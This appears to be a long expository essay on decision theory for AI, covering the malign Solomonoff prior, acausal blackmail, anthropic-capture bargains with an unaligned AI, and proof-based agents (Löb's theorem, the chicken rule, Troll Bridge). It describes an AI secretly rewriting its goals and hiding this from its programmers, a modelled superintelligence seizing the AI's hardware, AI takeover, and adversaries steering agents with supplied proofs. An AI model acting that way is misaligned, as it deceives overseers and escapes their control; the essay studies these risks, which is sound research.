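A system that only reports probabilities can't take the stakes into account. David Matolcsi (2024) gives an example in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. Humanity asks an honest, superintelligent Oracle whether the president will approve, ten years later, of fighting a neighbouring alien civilization or of accepting its demands. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at a decisive moment takes few resources, so it is probably in such a simulation. It guesses that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and that they will show it a satisfied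 president only if it recommends surrender. It therefore recommends surrender.

Matolcsi finds two faults in this procedure. First, the Oracle and the people it advises should have different beliefs about whether they are in a simulation, since a simulator interested only in the Oracle has no reason to simulate a farmer on the border in any detail. More seriously, people asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. If the Oracle is real, its answer affects large parts of a universe, but if it is in a simulation that uses little compute, its answer affects very little. For this reason, Matolcsi bets almost as if he were not in a simulation, though he thinks he quite probably is.

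### The universal prior

The 999 simulations were simply given. In 2016, Christiano argued that a well-known ideal of reasoning might give great weight to such a hypothesis without anyone suggesting it. The ideal is Solomonoff induction, which predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the sequence so far. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for its starting probabilities, the Solomonoff or "universal" prior:

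M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum includes every program p whose output begins with the sequence x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Meulemans and colleagues note that this method predicts the sequence accurately after enough observations if a computable process generates it.

The formula doesn't depend on how long a program runs. Mark Xu (2020) explains why this matters in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the fullest presentation of Christiano's argument. Suppose we want to predict what a certain person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates our universe from its beginning and then finds the keyboard. This second program takes vastly longer to run but may be shorter to write, because the universe's beginning is simpler to describe than the room. A third program simulates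 a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types. If that universe has simpler laws than ours, the third program could be the shortest.

Its inhabitants would then control part of the prediction. They could report accurately for as long as necessary, then report something false when the prediction is about to decide something they care about. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the kind of use that would tempt them, in which people want to know what someone would conclude after thinking for a year in a sealed room and act on the inductor's prediction. In one of Xu's examples, people ask which program they should write and run next, and the inhabitants of the other universe reply with a program that contains them.

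Xu tries to estimate how long such a program would be, using the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule and can form very complex patterns. Xu allows about 16 bytes for the rule, a starting pattern and a way of reading off the output, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for any universe that produces beings with goals. The estimate includes only 8 bytes for a pattern that leads to intelligent life, and nobody has found such a pattern.

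The important comparison is between this program and the ordinary hypothesis, which must specify our laws of physics and then pick out one particular sensor from everything in the universe. The inhabitants of the other universe can do the second part in fewer bits by ignoring places where nobody is making an important prediction. Xu guesses that they would care about one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on those would multiply their weight by 10⁹ to 10¹², which makes up for 30 to 40 extra bits of program.

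### Objections to the malign-prior argument

A program that predicts honestly and later deceives seems to incur the same penalty for extra bits as an impostor that imitates the agent before defecting. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and that the beings who evolve there devise the deception themselves.

Another objection is that beings from different universes would want different things, so their efforts would cancel out. But weight falls so steeply with length that a single simple universe may dominate any given question. Xu suggests that even a hundred equally influential universes could in effect hold a lottery, with each interfering 1% of the time. Xu takes more seriously the objection that simulating other universes would use computing power the beings could use for something else, and considers it an empirical question whether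 the influence is worth it.

The universal prior is also uncomputable, meaning that programs can approximate it more and more closely but never calculate it exactly. The beings in the argument live inside programs, so neither they nor anyone in the universes they simulate can calculate it. They would have to look for people using some practical substitute, which would almost certainly penalize slow programs. A program that simulates an entire universe before making its first prediction is extremely slow. The beings may therefore have no influence over the methods people use, even if they can influence the universal prior.

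Defenders of the argument answer that an agent can manipulate a method without being able to carry it out. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will make officials trust her without modelling the whole government. This is a fair point about influence in general, but it doesn't show that a slow program would keep much weight in a method designed to favour fast ones.

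A commenter on a later essay, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, proposes a version of the predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, and gives them all equal weight. A computer could in principle run it, and its total error would exceed that of any efficient predictor among those programs by no more than the number of bits needed to describe that predictor. Another commenter replies that the time limit would exclude accurate simulations of our universe, so the search might settle on a program that is a clever predictor with its own goals, which could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction.

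The two commenters disagree about whether the limit on total error prevents this. The limit restricts the sum of the errors, measured in bits, but not when they occur. A limit of 20 bits would allow twenty occasions on which the method gave a 50% chance to what then happened, or a single occasion on which it gave a chance of one in a million. If one decision matters far more than the rest, a limit on the total provides little protection.

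### Error or correct reasoning

Cole Wyeth, who wrote *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* in April 2025, used to reject the argument for a different reason. He thought that if the best possible reasoner concludes it is probably in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then we should believe the same about ourselves, and there is no attack to defend against.

Wyeth partly changed position after conversations at a conference, chiefly with Sam Eisenstat. Solomonoff induction treats its data as a sequence that could have come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. It doesn't start by assuming that something in the world is computing its predictions, although anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it. It therefore needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Simulators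 who care only about decision-makers would choose such a place, so the hypothesis that they exist doesn't need most of those extra bits. Wyeth compares this to arguing that God must exist because you are a thinking being and not a rock.

On this account, some of the weight given to simulators comes from a mistake that a reasoner would avoid if it took its own existence for granted. It is unclear how much weight would remain. Wei Dai, replying to an earlier essay by Wyeth, describes a civilization that runs a trillion simulations of our planet in a universe with the same laws as ours. Each simulation takes about as many bits to specify as the real planet, so together they far outweigh it. Waiting for signs of interference would not help much, because the simulators can stop each simulation once they have interfered and start a new one from the current state of the real planet, where nothing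 unusual has happened.

Dai's version assumes that civilizations like ours fairly often run such simulations. Wyeth adds that the simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, since a program needs more bits to point to a very late time. The simulators must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about influencing universes they will never visit. They may also have to coordinate with rivals who are hard to predict. The people they want to influence must be able to work out what the simulators want, or the interference achieves nothing. Wyeth finds no obvious flaw in the logic but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

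An agent could be right to think that it is probably in a simulation and still do best to ignore this, as the table shows for an agent with 10,000 at stake. If an agent reasoned better about its own place in the world, that would correct the bias Wyeth describes, but it wouldn't help the Oracle. The Oracle makes no obvious mistake about probability, and it gives a disastrous answer because it was built only to report probabilities.

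### Blackmail by a mind that the agent only models

An agent could be vulnerable even if it is certain that it is not in a simulation. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes an AI that models a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips. The AI concludes that the superintelligence would do something terrible unless the AI rewrote its own goals to favour paperclips and hid the change from its programmers. The AI derives both the threat and the demand from its own model, without receiving any message from the superintelligence.

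This kind of blackmail works only if the AI believes that the other mind would carry out the threat, and that whether it does so depends on what the AI decides. An AI that can't model such a mind, or that doesn't consider the kind of dependence FDT uses, can't be blackmailed this way. So the ability to reason about distant copies and predictors, which helps an agent in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, also makes this blackmail possible. FDT and UDT should refuse here for the same reason as in ordinary blackmail, but the AI would have to apply that reasoning correctly to a mind more capable than itself.

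Arbital lists two further dangers of modelling such minds. A sufficiently detailed model of a hostile superintelligence would be a hostile superintelligence running on the AI's hardware, and might find a way to take control. A detailed model of an alien civilization might contain beings who can suffer.

### Possible defences

As a defence, Arbital recommends building the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. No known task requires an AI with limited aims to think about distant superintelligences, so the restriction should barely reduce its usefulness. But the restriction may be hard to enforce. A capable AI could come to the subject by trying to explain, for example, why we see no sign of other civilizations, and its designers would have to stop it from following that line of thought. The AI would also need a way to recognize the forbidden subject without exploring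 it.

A second defence is a policy of refusing simulators' demands. One commenter on Wyeth's essay argues that malign priors are really a problem for decision theory, because simulators will only try to influence agents that would give in. Others reply that an agent must know its situation before it can apply such a policy, and that it gets this knowledge from its prior. A malign hypothesis would make the agent believe that most of its options were likely to end in catastrophe, without identifying this as blackmail. Refusal therefore protects an agent that has recognized a simulator's demand, like the one in the table, but not one whose beliefs about the world have already been distorted.

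The third defence is to give the AI goals that don't refer to the hidden causes of its inputs. A simulator can change what an AI believes about its programmers' wishes, but a person standing next to the real machine can still press a button that the AI detects directly. Yudkowsky suggests being wary of designs in which a false belief about the environment could cause a catastrophe without any such direct check. This defence works only for inputs the AI is receiving now. It wouldn't have protected the Oracle, whose task was defined entirely by what it would observe in ten years, because a simulator can promise to arrange future observations.

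Although Christiano devised the malign-prior argument, he finds the danger of an AI modelling a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". In a reply on the Arbital page, he says the danger would matter only if speculating about aliens were a much better route to powerful AI than whatever people were already doing, which would mean that AI development had become hopelessly slow. He adds that an AI with so much computing power would be thinking about how to think, and that the main issue would be whether it could judge its own robustness accurately, a problem researchers have to solve anyway. He also worries that raising weak concerns that sound crazy will make people less willing to listen to well-founded ones.

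Yudkowsky answers that he means an AI with enough computing power to be extremely dangerous, which is safe only because its goals lead it to use a fraction of that power. If such an AI modelled a smaller mind without those limits, the smaller mind could be more dangerous than the AI itself. He agrees that this is not the problem to raise first with people who already find AI risk hard to take seriously. He and Christiano disagree partly about what kind of AI people will build. Christiano's second point assumes an AI that can manage its own thinking, while Yudkowsky's example is an AI that its designers have deliberately held back.

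### Promising simulations to an unaligned AI

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list that humanity could use the same method in its own favour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed the idea under the name "anthropic capture", and Matolcsi sets out a detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024).

Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, spreads through much of the universe, and then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. Whenever an unaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators check whether it changes its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does so before becoming intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, they give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, the most it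 can expect is a server to run on.

An unaligned AI that takes over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in a simulation. If it wants as many planets as possible, it should spare us whenever its probability of being in such a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Soares had already argued against several weaker plans of this kind. An agent that follows FDT cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. He thinks a superintelligence would recognize simulations built with present technology because reality contains far more computing power. Trained AI systems have, however, mistaken real settings for simulated ones. People also could not compensate the AI with resources it had left them. If it gave up half the universe and later received 1% back, it would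 have 51% when it could have had everything. He also expects it to ignore threats to punish its simulated copies.

Matolcsi replies that his version avoids these problems. The simulators would be a civilization with the resources of a universe, in a world where AI alignment had been solved. They would ask for one planet and offer ten. They would also treat even an uncooperative AI well enough that it had no reason to regret its creation, so he doesn't regard the offer as a threat.

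In the discussion below the essay, Soares objects that the simulations are unnecessary. An AI that chooses by policy considers how much the successful worlds give in total and how much weight those worlds have. If they have 20% of the weight, any offer above four planets outweighs one planet in the other 80%, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideal reasoner, but thinks the first AI to take over may not be one. An AI that just counts the places where it might be would respond to a large number of simulations.

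Soares also doubts that the successful worlds have anything like that weight. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which history constantly splits into branches. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival may not know which outcome is nearly inevitable, and the share of branches where it survives could be tiny. If survival required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors could offer all the matter they own and still not get a single star in return.

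Matolcsi answers that the survivors needn't have split off from us recently. Soares concedes that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they began fifty years ago, when they could have changed who was born. But survivors from more distant branches would have more lost populations to rescue and less attachment to ours. They would also face competition, since unaligned AIs elsewhere could make offers too. However, the proposal asks the AI to commit early, when it may know no better than we do which outcome was inevitable.

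Wei Dai questions whether the survivors would keep the promise, since nothing we do now can bind people who are no longer in danger. They might treat it as an adult treats a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well honour a solemn childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of a fortune that way. Another commenter notes that a victorious AI could also run simulations, ones in which young AIs gain nothing by sparing anyone, and that it would have far more resources for this if humanity's chances had been poor. Matolcsi replies that the reward takes more resources than the simulations, and that an AI interested only in paperclips would have little reason to commit more resources than people who want to save the Earth.

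Sparing humanity may also mean giving up more than one planet. If it slowed the AI's expansion by a year, about three galaxies would move out of reach, according to an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that Matolcsi cites. Matolcsi thinks humanity could still compensate the AI, because three galaxies are about one part in five billion of what is reachable. He doesn't claim that the bargain would make a takeover safe. An AI in a hurry might still kill a great many people while taking power, because losing a few of its ten planets would matter less to it than a better chance of winning.

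## What has been proved about agents that decide by searching for proofs

FDT takes its graph of dependences as given, and nobody knows how to draw that graph for an arbitrary agent in an arbitrary world. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that needs no graph. They treat the whole environment as a program, E(), which computes an outcome and may run the agent's own program, A(), in any number of places. The agent has the source code of both. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the natural numbers, and adopts the first policy that it can prove leads to a good outcome:

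```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy p:
        if PA proves "if A() = p, then E() = o":
            return p
return the first policy on the list
```

PA is a theory of numbers, but we can encode programs and proofs as numbers. PA can therefore prove facts about what programs do, including facts about what PA itself can prove.

In retro blackmail, the researcher uses the agent's original code to predict whether it would pay. Soares and Fallenstein leave out the agent's chance to modify itself and list three outcomes, in millions of dollars: 0 if no demand comes, −100 if the agent pays, and −150 if it refuses after the researcher has released the virus. The agent first searches for a proof that some action leads to 0. There is no such proof for paying, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. But if A() returns "refuse", the researcher's run of A() does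 too, and no demand comes. PA can prove this, so the agent refuses.

This method is attractive because the agent never has to list its copies, since the proof accounts for them. Vladimir Slepnev gives another example in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). He writes Newcomb's problem as a program that calls A() once to fill the boxes and once to collect the money. Whatever code A() contains, the program implies that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If someone scrambles the program, the agent still gets the right answer as long as PA can prove that the scrambled version is equivalent to the original. PA cannot prove this for every equivalent program.

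The method also has drawbacks. A search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends, so the agent needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best policy, not a practical method. More seriously, the agent can only use proofs of definite outcomes, so it has no basis for choosing when the outcome depends on chance. PA may also be too weak to prove what the agent needs, especially if other agents are searching for proofs about this one.

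Even an agent that finds all the proofs it needs can do badly. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent, which can simulate the human perfectly, proves that its best option is to write 1.

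### Löb's theorem

Most of the results about these agents depend on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA proves S. With □S standing for "PA proves S", this is:

If PA ⊢ □S → S, then PA ⊢ S.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □S → S only for sentences S that it also proves, even though □S → S only expresses confidence in PA's own proofs. Let S be "0 = 1". Since PA proves that 0 is not 1, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. If PA proved that claim, it would also prove 0 = 1, so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

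The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence T that refers to itself: "if PA proves T, then S". If PA proves T, it also proves that it proves T, and so it proves S. The theorem assumes PA can prove that S is true if PA proves S. PA can therefore prove that if it proves T, then S is true. This is T itself, so PA proves T. PA can also prove that it proves T, and so it proves S.

Löb's theorem makes some proofs self-fulfilling. Consider a program that returns 5 if PA proves that the program returns 5, and returns 10 otherwise. PA can prove from the code that if PA proves the program returns 5, then the program returns 5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program returns 5, so the program returns 5.

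### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. For each note, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take this note, I get that much". Once it has one such statement for each note, it takes the note with the higher figure. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains how this agent can end up with $5:

1. PA proves that if the agent takes the $5 note, it gets $5. This follows directly from the code.
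2. PA proves that the agent finds this proof.
3. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5 note.
4. Then PA also proves that the agent does not take the $10 note.
5. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So PA also proves "if the agent takes the $10 note, it gets $0".
6. The agent finds this proof before any proof that the $10 note is worth something else.
7. The agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5 note.
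8. Steps 3 to 7 establish that if PA proves the agent takes the $5 note, then it does take it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5 note.

If PA proves only truths, the agent takes the $5 note. "If the agent takes the $10 note, it gets $0" is a spurious counterfactual, because it is true only in virtue of the agent not taking the $10 note, whatever that note is worth. The agent has made no logical error, but because it takes the $5 note, it never finds out that the $10 note would have given it more.

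Steps 2 and 6 depend on what PA can prove about the order in which the agent searches. They can't hold for every agent, because the same argument would then also prove that the agent takes the $10 note, and PA would be inconsistent. Whether an agent falls into the trap therefore depends on the order in which it tries possible payoffs, which a programmer might think harmless.

### An adversary who supplies the proofs

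An adversary can set this trap deliberately. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev (posting as cousin_it) describes an agent that accepts proofs from an outside program. Action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. The agent checks each proof it receives and takes an action if the proof is valid and shows that the action yields some amount and that not taking it yields no more.

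The adversary's program searches for a proof of one sentence: "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not take action 1 it gets at most 5". If a proof exists, the program finds it and passes it to the agent, which checks it and takes action 1. The first half of the sentence is then true because action 1 yields 5, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves the sentence. The agent therefore receives a valid proof and settles for 5.

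Checking proofs therefore doesn't protect an agent from someone who chooses which proofs it sees. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these problems with Slepnev, points out in the comments that the adversary's program differs from an ordinary proof search only in that it ignores natural arguments. He writes that if you take such a program seriously, "it can argue you into doing anything at all".

The same thing could happen without an adversary. Suppose the environment carries out a long calculation before paying 10 for action 2. The natural proof that action 2 is better must include that calculation, while the spurious proof for action 1 can leave it out. A proof search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. Commenters also asked whether an adversary who controlled only the environment could fool an agent that searches through proofs in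 order of length. One proposed several constructions, but Slepnev questioned steps in the arguments, and the discussion did not settle the question.

### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy for spurious counterfactuals was an extra instruction, which he first worded as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action at once. This rule became known as playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule.

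If PA proves only truths, the agent never acts on the rule. PA cannot prove that the agent will leave the $10 note, because the agent would then take it, and PA would have proved something false. Without that proof, step 5 of the five-and-ten argument has no basis.

Slepnev uses the rule to prove that his agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. PA proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If PA also proved that one-boxing pays $42, it would prove that the agent does not one-box. The chicken rule would then make the agent one-box, so PA would again be wrong. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs, $1,000,000 and $1,000, and takes one box. The same argument works for the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. An earlier version avoided spurious proofs by limiting proof length, but the limit was arbitrary.

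Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has no explicit chicken rule, but searching from the best outcome to the worst has the same effect. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a proof that taking one of the notes leads to $10. It could prove this of the $5 note only by proving that it won't take that note. It would then take the note, and PA would be inconsistent, because it can also prove that the agent took it. So if PA is consistent, the first proof the agent finds is that taking the $10 note leads to $10. In general, an agent that applies the algorithm to itself chooses the best policy that has a provable outcome.

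Benson-Tilsen studies a simple class of agents that have a halting oracle and try the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order. For each action, such an agent ends up believing either the true payoff or the one it tried first. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the $5 note if it tries $5 first for that note and $0 first for the $10 note. Benson-Tilsen proves that trying the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are. If an agent using this order proved that it would not take an action, it would credit that action with the highest possible payoff, so the order works like the chicken rule.

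The guarantee applies only when an agent evaluates its own options. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always picks Low. The search can still identify Medium as the best choice for this program, although High is worth more. This causes no contradiction, because the program picks Low regardless of the search's result. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be before it makes sense to talk about its options, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

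Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. An alternative is for the agent to act at random occasionally, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev objects that this causes difficulty when the environment contains several copies of the agent. If all the copies use the same random source, the problem statement in effect includes the locations of the agent's copies. If each copy uses its own, the agent can't learn from the random deviations what happens when all the copies choose differently. *Threatening to do the impossible* also rejects random choice and proposes a proof-based method for reasoning about an option that the agent cannot logically take.

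### Proof length as a test of counterlogicals

The chicken rule stops an agent from finding certain spurious counterfactuals, but it isn't a general test for whether a counterlogical is genuine. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B is what would really happen if A were true. This is plausible in the five-and-ten problem, where the proof that taking the $10 note pays $10 comes straight from the code, while a proof that taking it pays $0 must first establish that the agent will not take it.

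Sam Eisenstat refuted the conjecture with two short programs, which he sets out in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
U():  when A() returns 2, pay 5
      when A() returns 1, pay 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not

A():  look for a PA proof of "if A() = 1, then U() = 10"
      return 1 if such a proof exists, and 2 otherwise
```

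PA has a short proof that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0, even though we would expect action 1 to pay 10 because PA is consistent. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA must be consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0. The agent's search must also have succeeded, because otherwise the agent would not take action 1. So PA proves that action 1 leads to 10, and it can also prove that the agent takes action 1. PA can therefore prove that the payoff is 10. Since the payoff can be 10 only if PA is consistent, PA can also prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do. The supposition is therefore false, and if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0.

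PA cannot prove that action 1 leads to a payoff other than 0. By Garrabrant's test, therefore, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. In fact, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

Eisenstat traces the mistake to the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its proof search succeeded". The search causes the action, so this step infers a cause from its effect. The inference is valid, and someone who saw the agent take action 1 could properly make it. But we don't mean to include it when we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1. In Pearl's causal graphs, the "do" operation prevents such inferences by cutting the arrows that lead into the action. Eisenstat's example shows that logic still lacks a good equivalent of this operation.

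The conjecture also fails if the agent searches only for proofs up to some length. PA can then prove that action 1 leads to 10, because running the agent shows that it takes action 2, so anything follows from its taking action 1. The misleading proof remains short, but this one must be longer than the agent's limit, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the idea by adding the facts we want to hold fixed as assumptions. If we assume that PA is consistent and the agent takes action 1, we can prove a payoff of 10 in a few steps, while proving a payoff of 0 requires a longer argument using Gödel's theorem. This gives the expected answer for Eisenstat's programs, but he found a counterexample to the new version too.

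### Troll Bridge

In Eisenstat's example, an agent wrongly connects its action with the consistency of PA. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents another of Eisenstat's results as a story in which the same mistake determines what the agent expects. An agent that wants to cross a river gets 10 for crossing by the bridge and 0 for wading. If it crosses the bridge for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the first version, the agent's reason counts as bad if PA is inconsistent, because an inconsistent PA proves everything and would lead the agent to cross whatever the danger.

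The agent looks for the highest payoff it can prove for any action, and stays off the bridge if it finds no proof. Since PA can't prove its own consistency, we would expect the agent to be unsure about the bridge. Instead it proves that the bridge will explode:

1. Suppose PA proves that if the agent crosses, it gets −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Given its code, the agent crosses only if PA has proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
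4. PA has therefore proved two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the agent does not cross.
5. From "the agent does not cross", PA can prove that crossing leads to 10. It can also prove that an agent with such a proof crosses. So PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it does not, which makes PA inconsistent.
6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
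7. Steps 2 to 6 establish that if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

The agent stays off the bridge. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode and to its reasoning as if crossing could make PA inconsistent, but not to the decision itself, because an agent that requires proof of safety can't get it here. One commenter noted that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proof. Demski answers that the troll can then count crossing by default as a bad reason, and the argument should work again.

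Demski calls this "the real smoking lesion". Like the lesion, an inconsistency in the agent's logic would both make the agent cross and cause it harm. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence of the inconsistency. An agent that adds "I cross" to its premises and works out what follows treats its own action as an observation, as EDT does.

### Troll Bridge with probabilities

Demski considers an agent that weighs risks, assigning probability 1 to whatever is provable and 0 to whatever is refutable. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses, which is a form of the chicken rule. If it gives not crossing a probability of zero, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and doesn't cross if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of zero.

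Suppose the agent crosses even though it is provable that crossing leads to −10. It can't have crossed to get higher expected utility, because it was certain that crossing would be worse than staying. It must have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of zero, so the troll blows up the bridge. Again, if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing leads to −10, and the agent stays.

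The size of the penalty makes no difference. If the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001, the agent could still prove in the same way that crossing leads to a payoff below 0. An ordinary comparison of risks would favour crossing if the chance of crossing safely were above about one in ten million, but this agent never makes that comparison because it is certain of the bad outcome. It therefore misses a payoff of 10, even though the troll would have left it alone if it had crossed because it expected to gain.

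Experience doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. A similar proof applies if the agent occasionally crosses at random to learn what happens and the troll counts this as a bad reason for crossing. Demski adds that an agent using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 on each trip, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

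An agent that reasons logically about its own code becomes certain of disaster whatever it believed at first, but this doesn't happen to an agent that learns only by trial and error. If that agent starts out pessimistic, it may never learn to cross, because the troll blows up the bridge whenever it crosses to explore. If it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses every time and is right to do so.

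### Disagreement over the agent's reasoning

Some commenters think the agent that requires proof is reasoning well. One puts its case roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. Elsewhere, defenders of proof-based decision theory have said that it makes sense here for the agent to think it controls whether PA is consistent, and that the problem is unfair.

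Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players give up their queens, that a poor player would play the next moves badly, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. In the discussion, Demski concedes that this reasoning can be sensible if the player has independent reason to think the move is a sign of poor play, but it is circular if the move seems foolish only because the player expects to play badly after making it.

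The probabilistic version is the stronger case against the agent. An agent that acts only on proof has some reason to distrust any crossing, because it can never prove that its logic is consistent. A probabilistic agent can take a calculated risk, so crossing need not mean that anything is wrong with it. Its only reason to be certain that crossing is bad is a proof that works because the agent would act on it. Another commenter suggests that an observer should infer the agent's inconsistency from its crossing, while the agent itself should consider only what crossing would cause. The agent would then cross, but it would also lose the ability to recognize its copies, which was the reason for searching for proofs.

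Removing the chicken rule would make the troll harmless but bring back spurious counterfactuals, which Demski thinks are much more common than such trolls. One commenter proposes that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski replies that the proof is short, so the agent might find it before it had thought long enough to decide anything sensibly. Demski's own approach lets the agent learn from experience what its actions lead to, even if its expectations about actions it doesn't take conflict with what it could prove. This gives up the rule that an agent must believe whatever follows logically from supposing that it takes an action.

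### Limits of the idealization

The positive theorems assume an agent with a halting oracle, the complete source code of a deterministic environment, and a theory that proves only truths. Under these conditions, a program with only one possible output can compare its options and choose the best one that has a provable outcome. This answers the worry that choice makes no sense for a deterministic program, at least for problems where the necessary proofs exist. Those proofs don't exist for many games between different programs, and Slepnev had no good solution when the players' payoffs or algorithms differed.

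No real agent has a halting oracle, but limited computing power doesn't remove the danger, because versions of Löb's theorem also exist for proofs of limited length. Demski notes that these versions need extra assumptions, since a limited search may never find the harmful proof. Whether a practical reasoner would find it therefore depends on which proofs it tries and in what order, and the theorems don't predict either for a system whose reasoning comes from training.

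Demski uses situations like Troll Bridge to test theories of counterfactuals and doesn't claim that they are common. The adversary's proof-supplying program is closer to a practical concern, since a system could easily accept checked proofs from a source it doesn't control. But that result covers only an agent that acts on any valid proof of a particular form. An agent that also ran the environment's code separately for each action would notice that action 2 yields 10, if it could find every place where the environment runs the agent's program.

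*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on this question considered agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, and Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for them. The paper instead examines agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of UDT. Stuart Armstrong had noted that the obstacle to this kind of self-trust does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Troll Bridge still applies to such an agent if it assigns probability 1 to everything it proves.

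## Agents that are uncertain about logic

An agent that chooses by searching for proofs has no basis for choosing when it finds none. People, however, have opinions about statements they haven't proved. Someone who has never calculated the trillionth digit of pi will think it as likely to be even as odd, and a programmer can be fairly sure what a program will print before running it. An agent could hold similar opinions about its own program. It could then treat "My program returns 1" as an open question, even if the statement is logically false, and ask what to expect if it turned out to be true.

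*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares logical uncertainty with the ordinary kind. You may know a computer's program and still be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see. This is ordinary uncertainty, and you can't resolve it by reasoning. Your uncertainty is logical if the program instead reports whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and you haven't had time to work it out, since you could resolve it by calculating the digit.

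Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the digit is 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

### Beliefs as market prices

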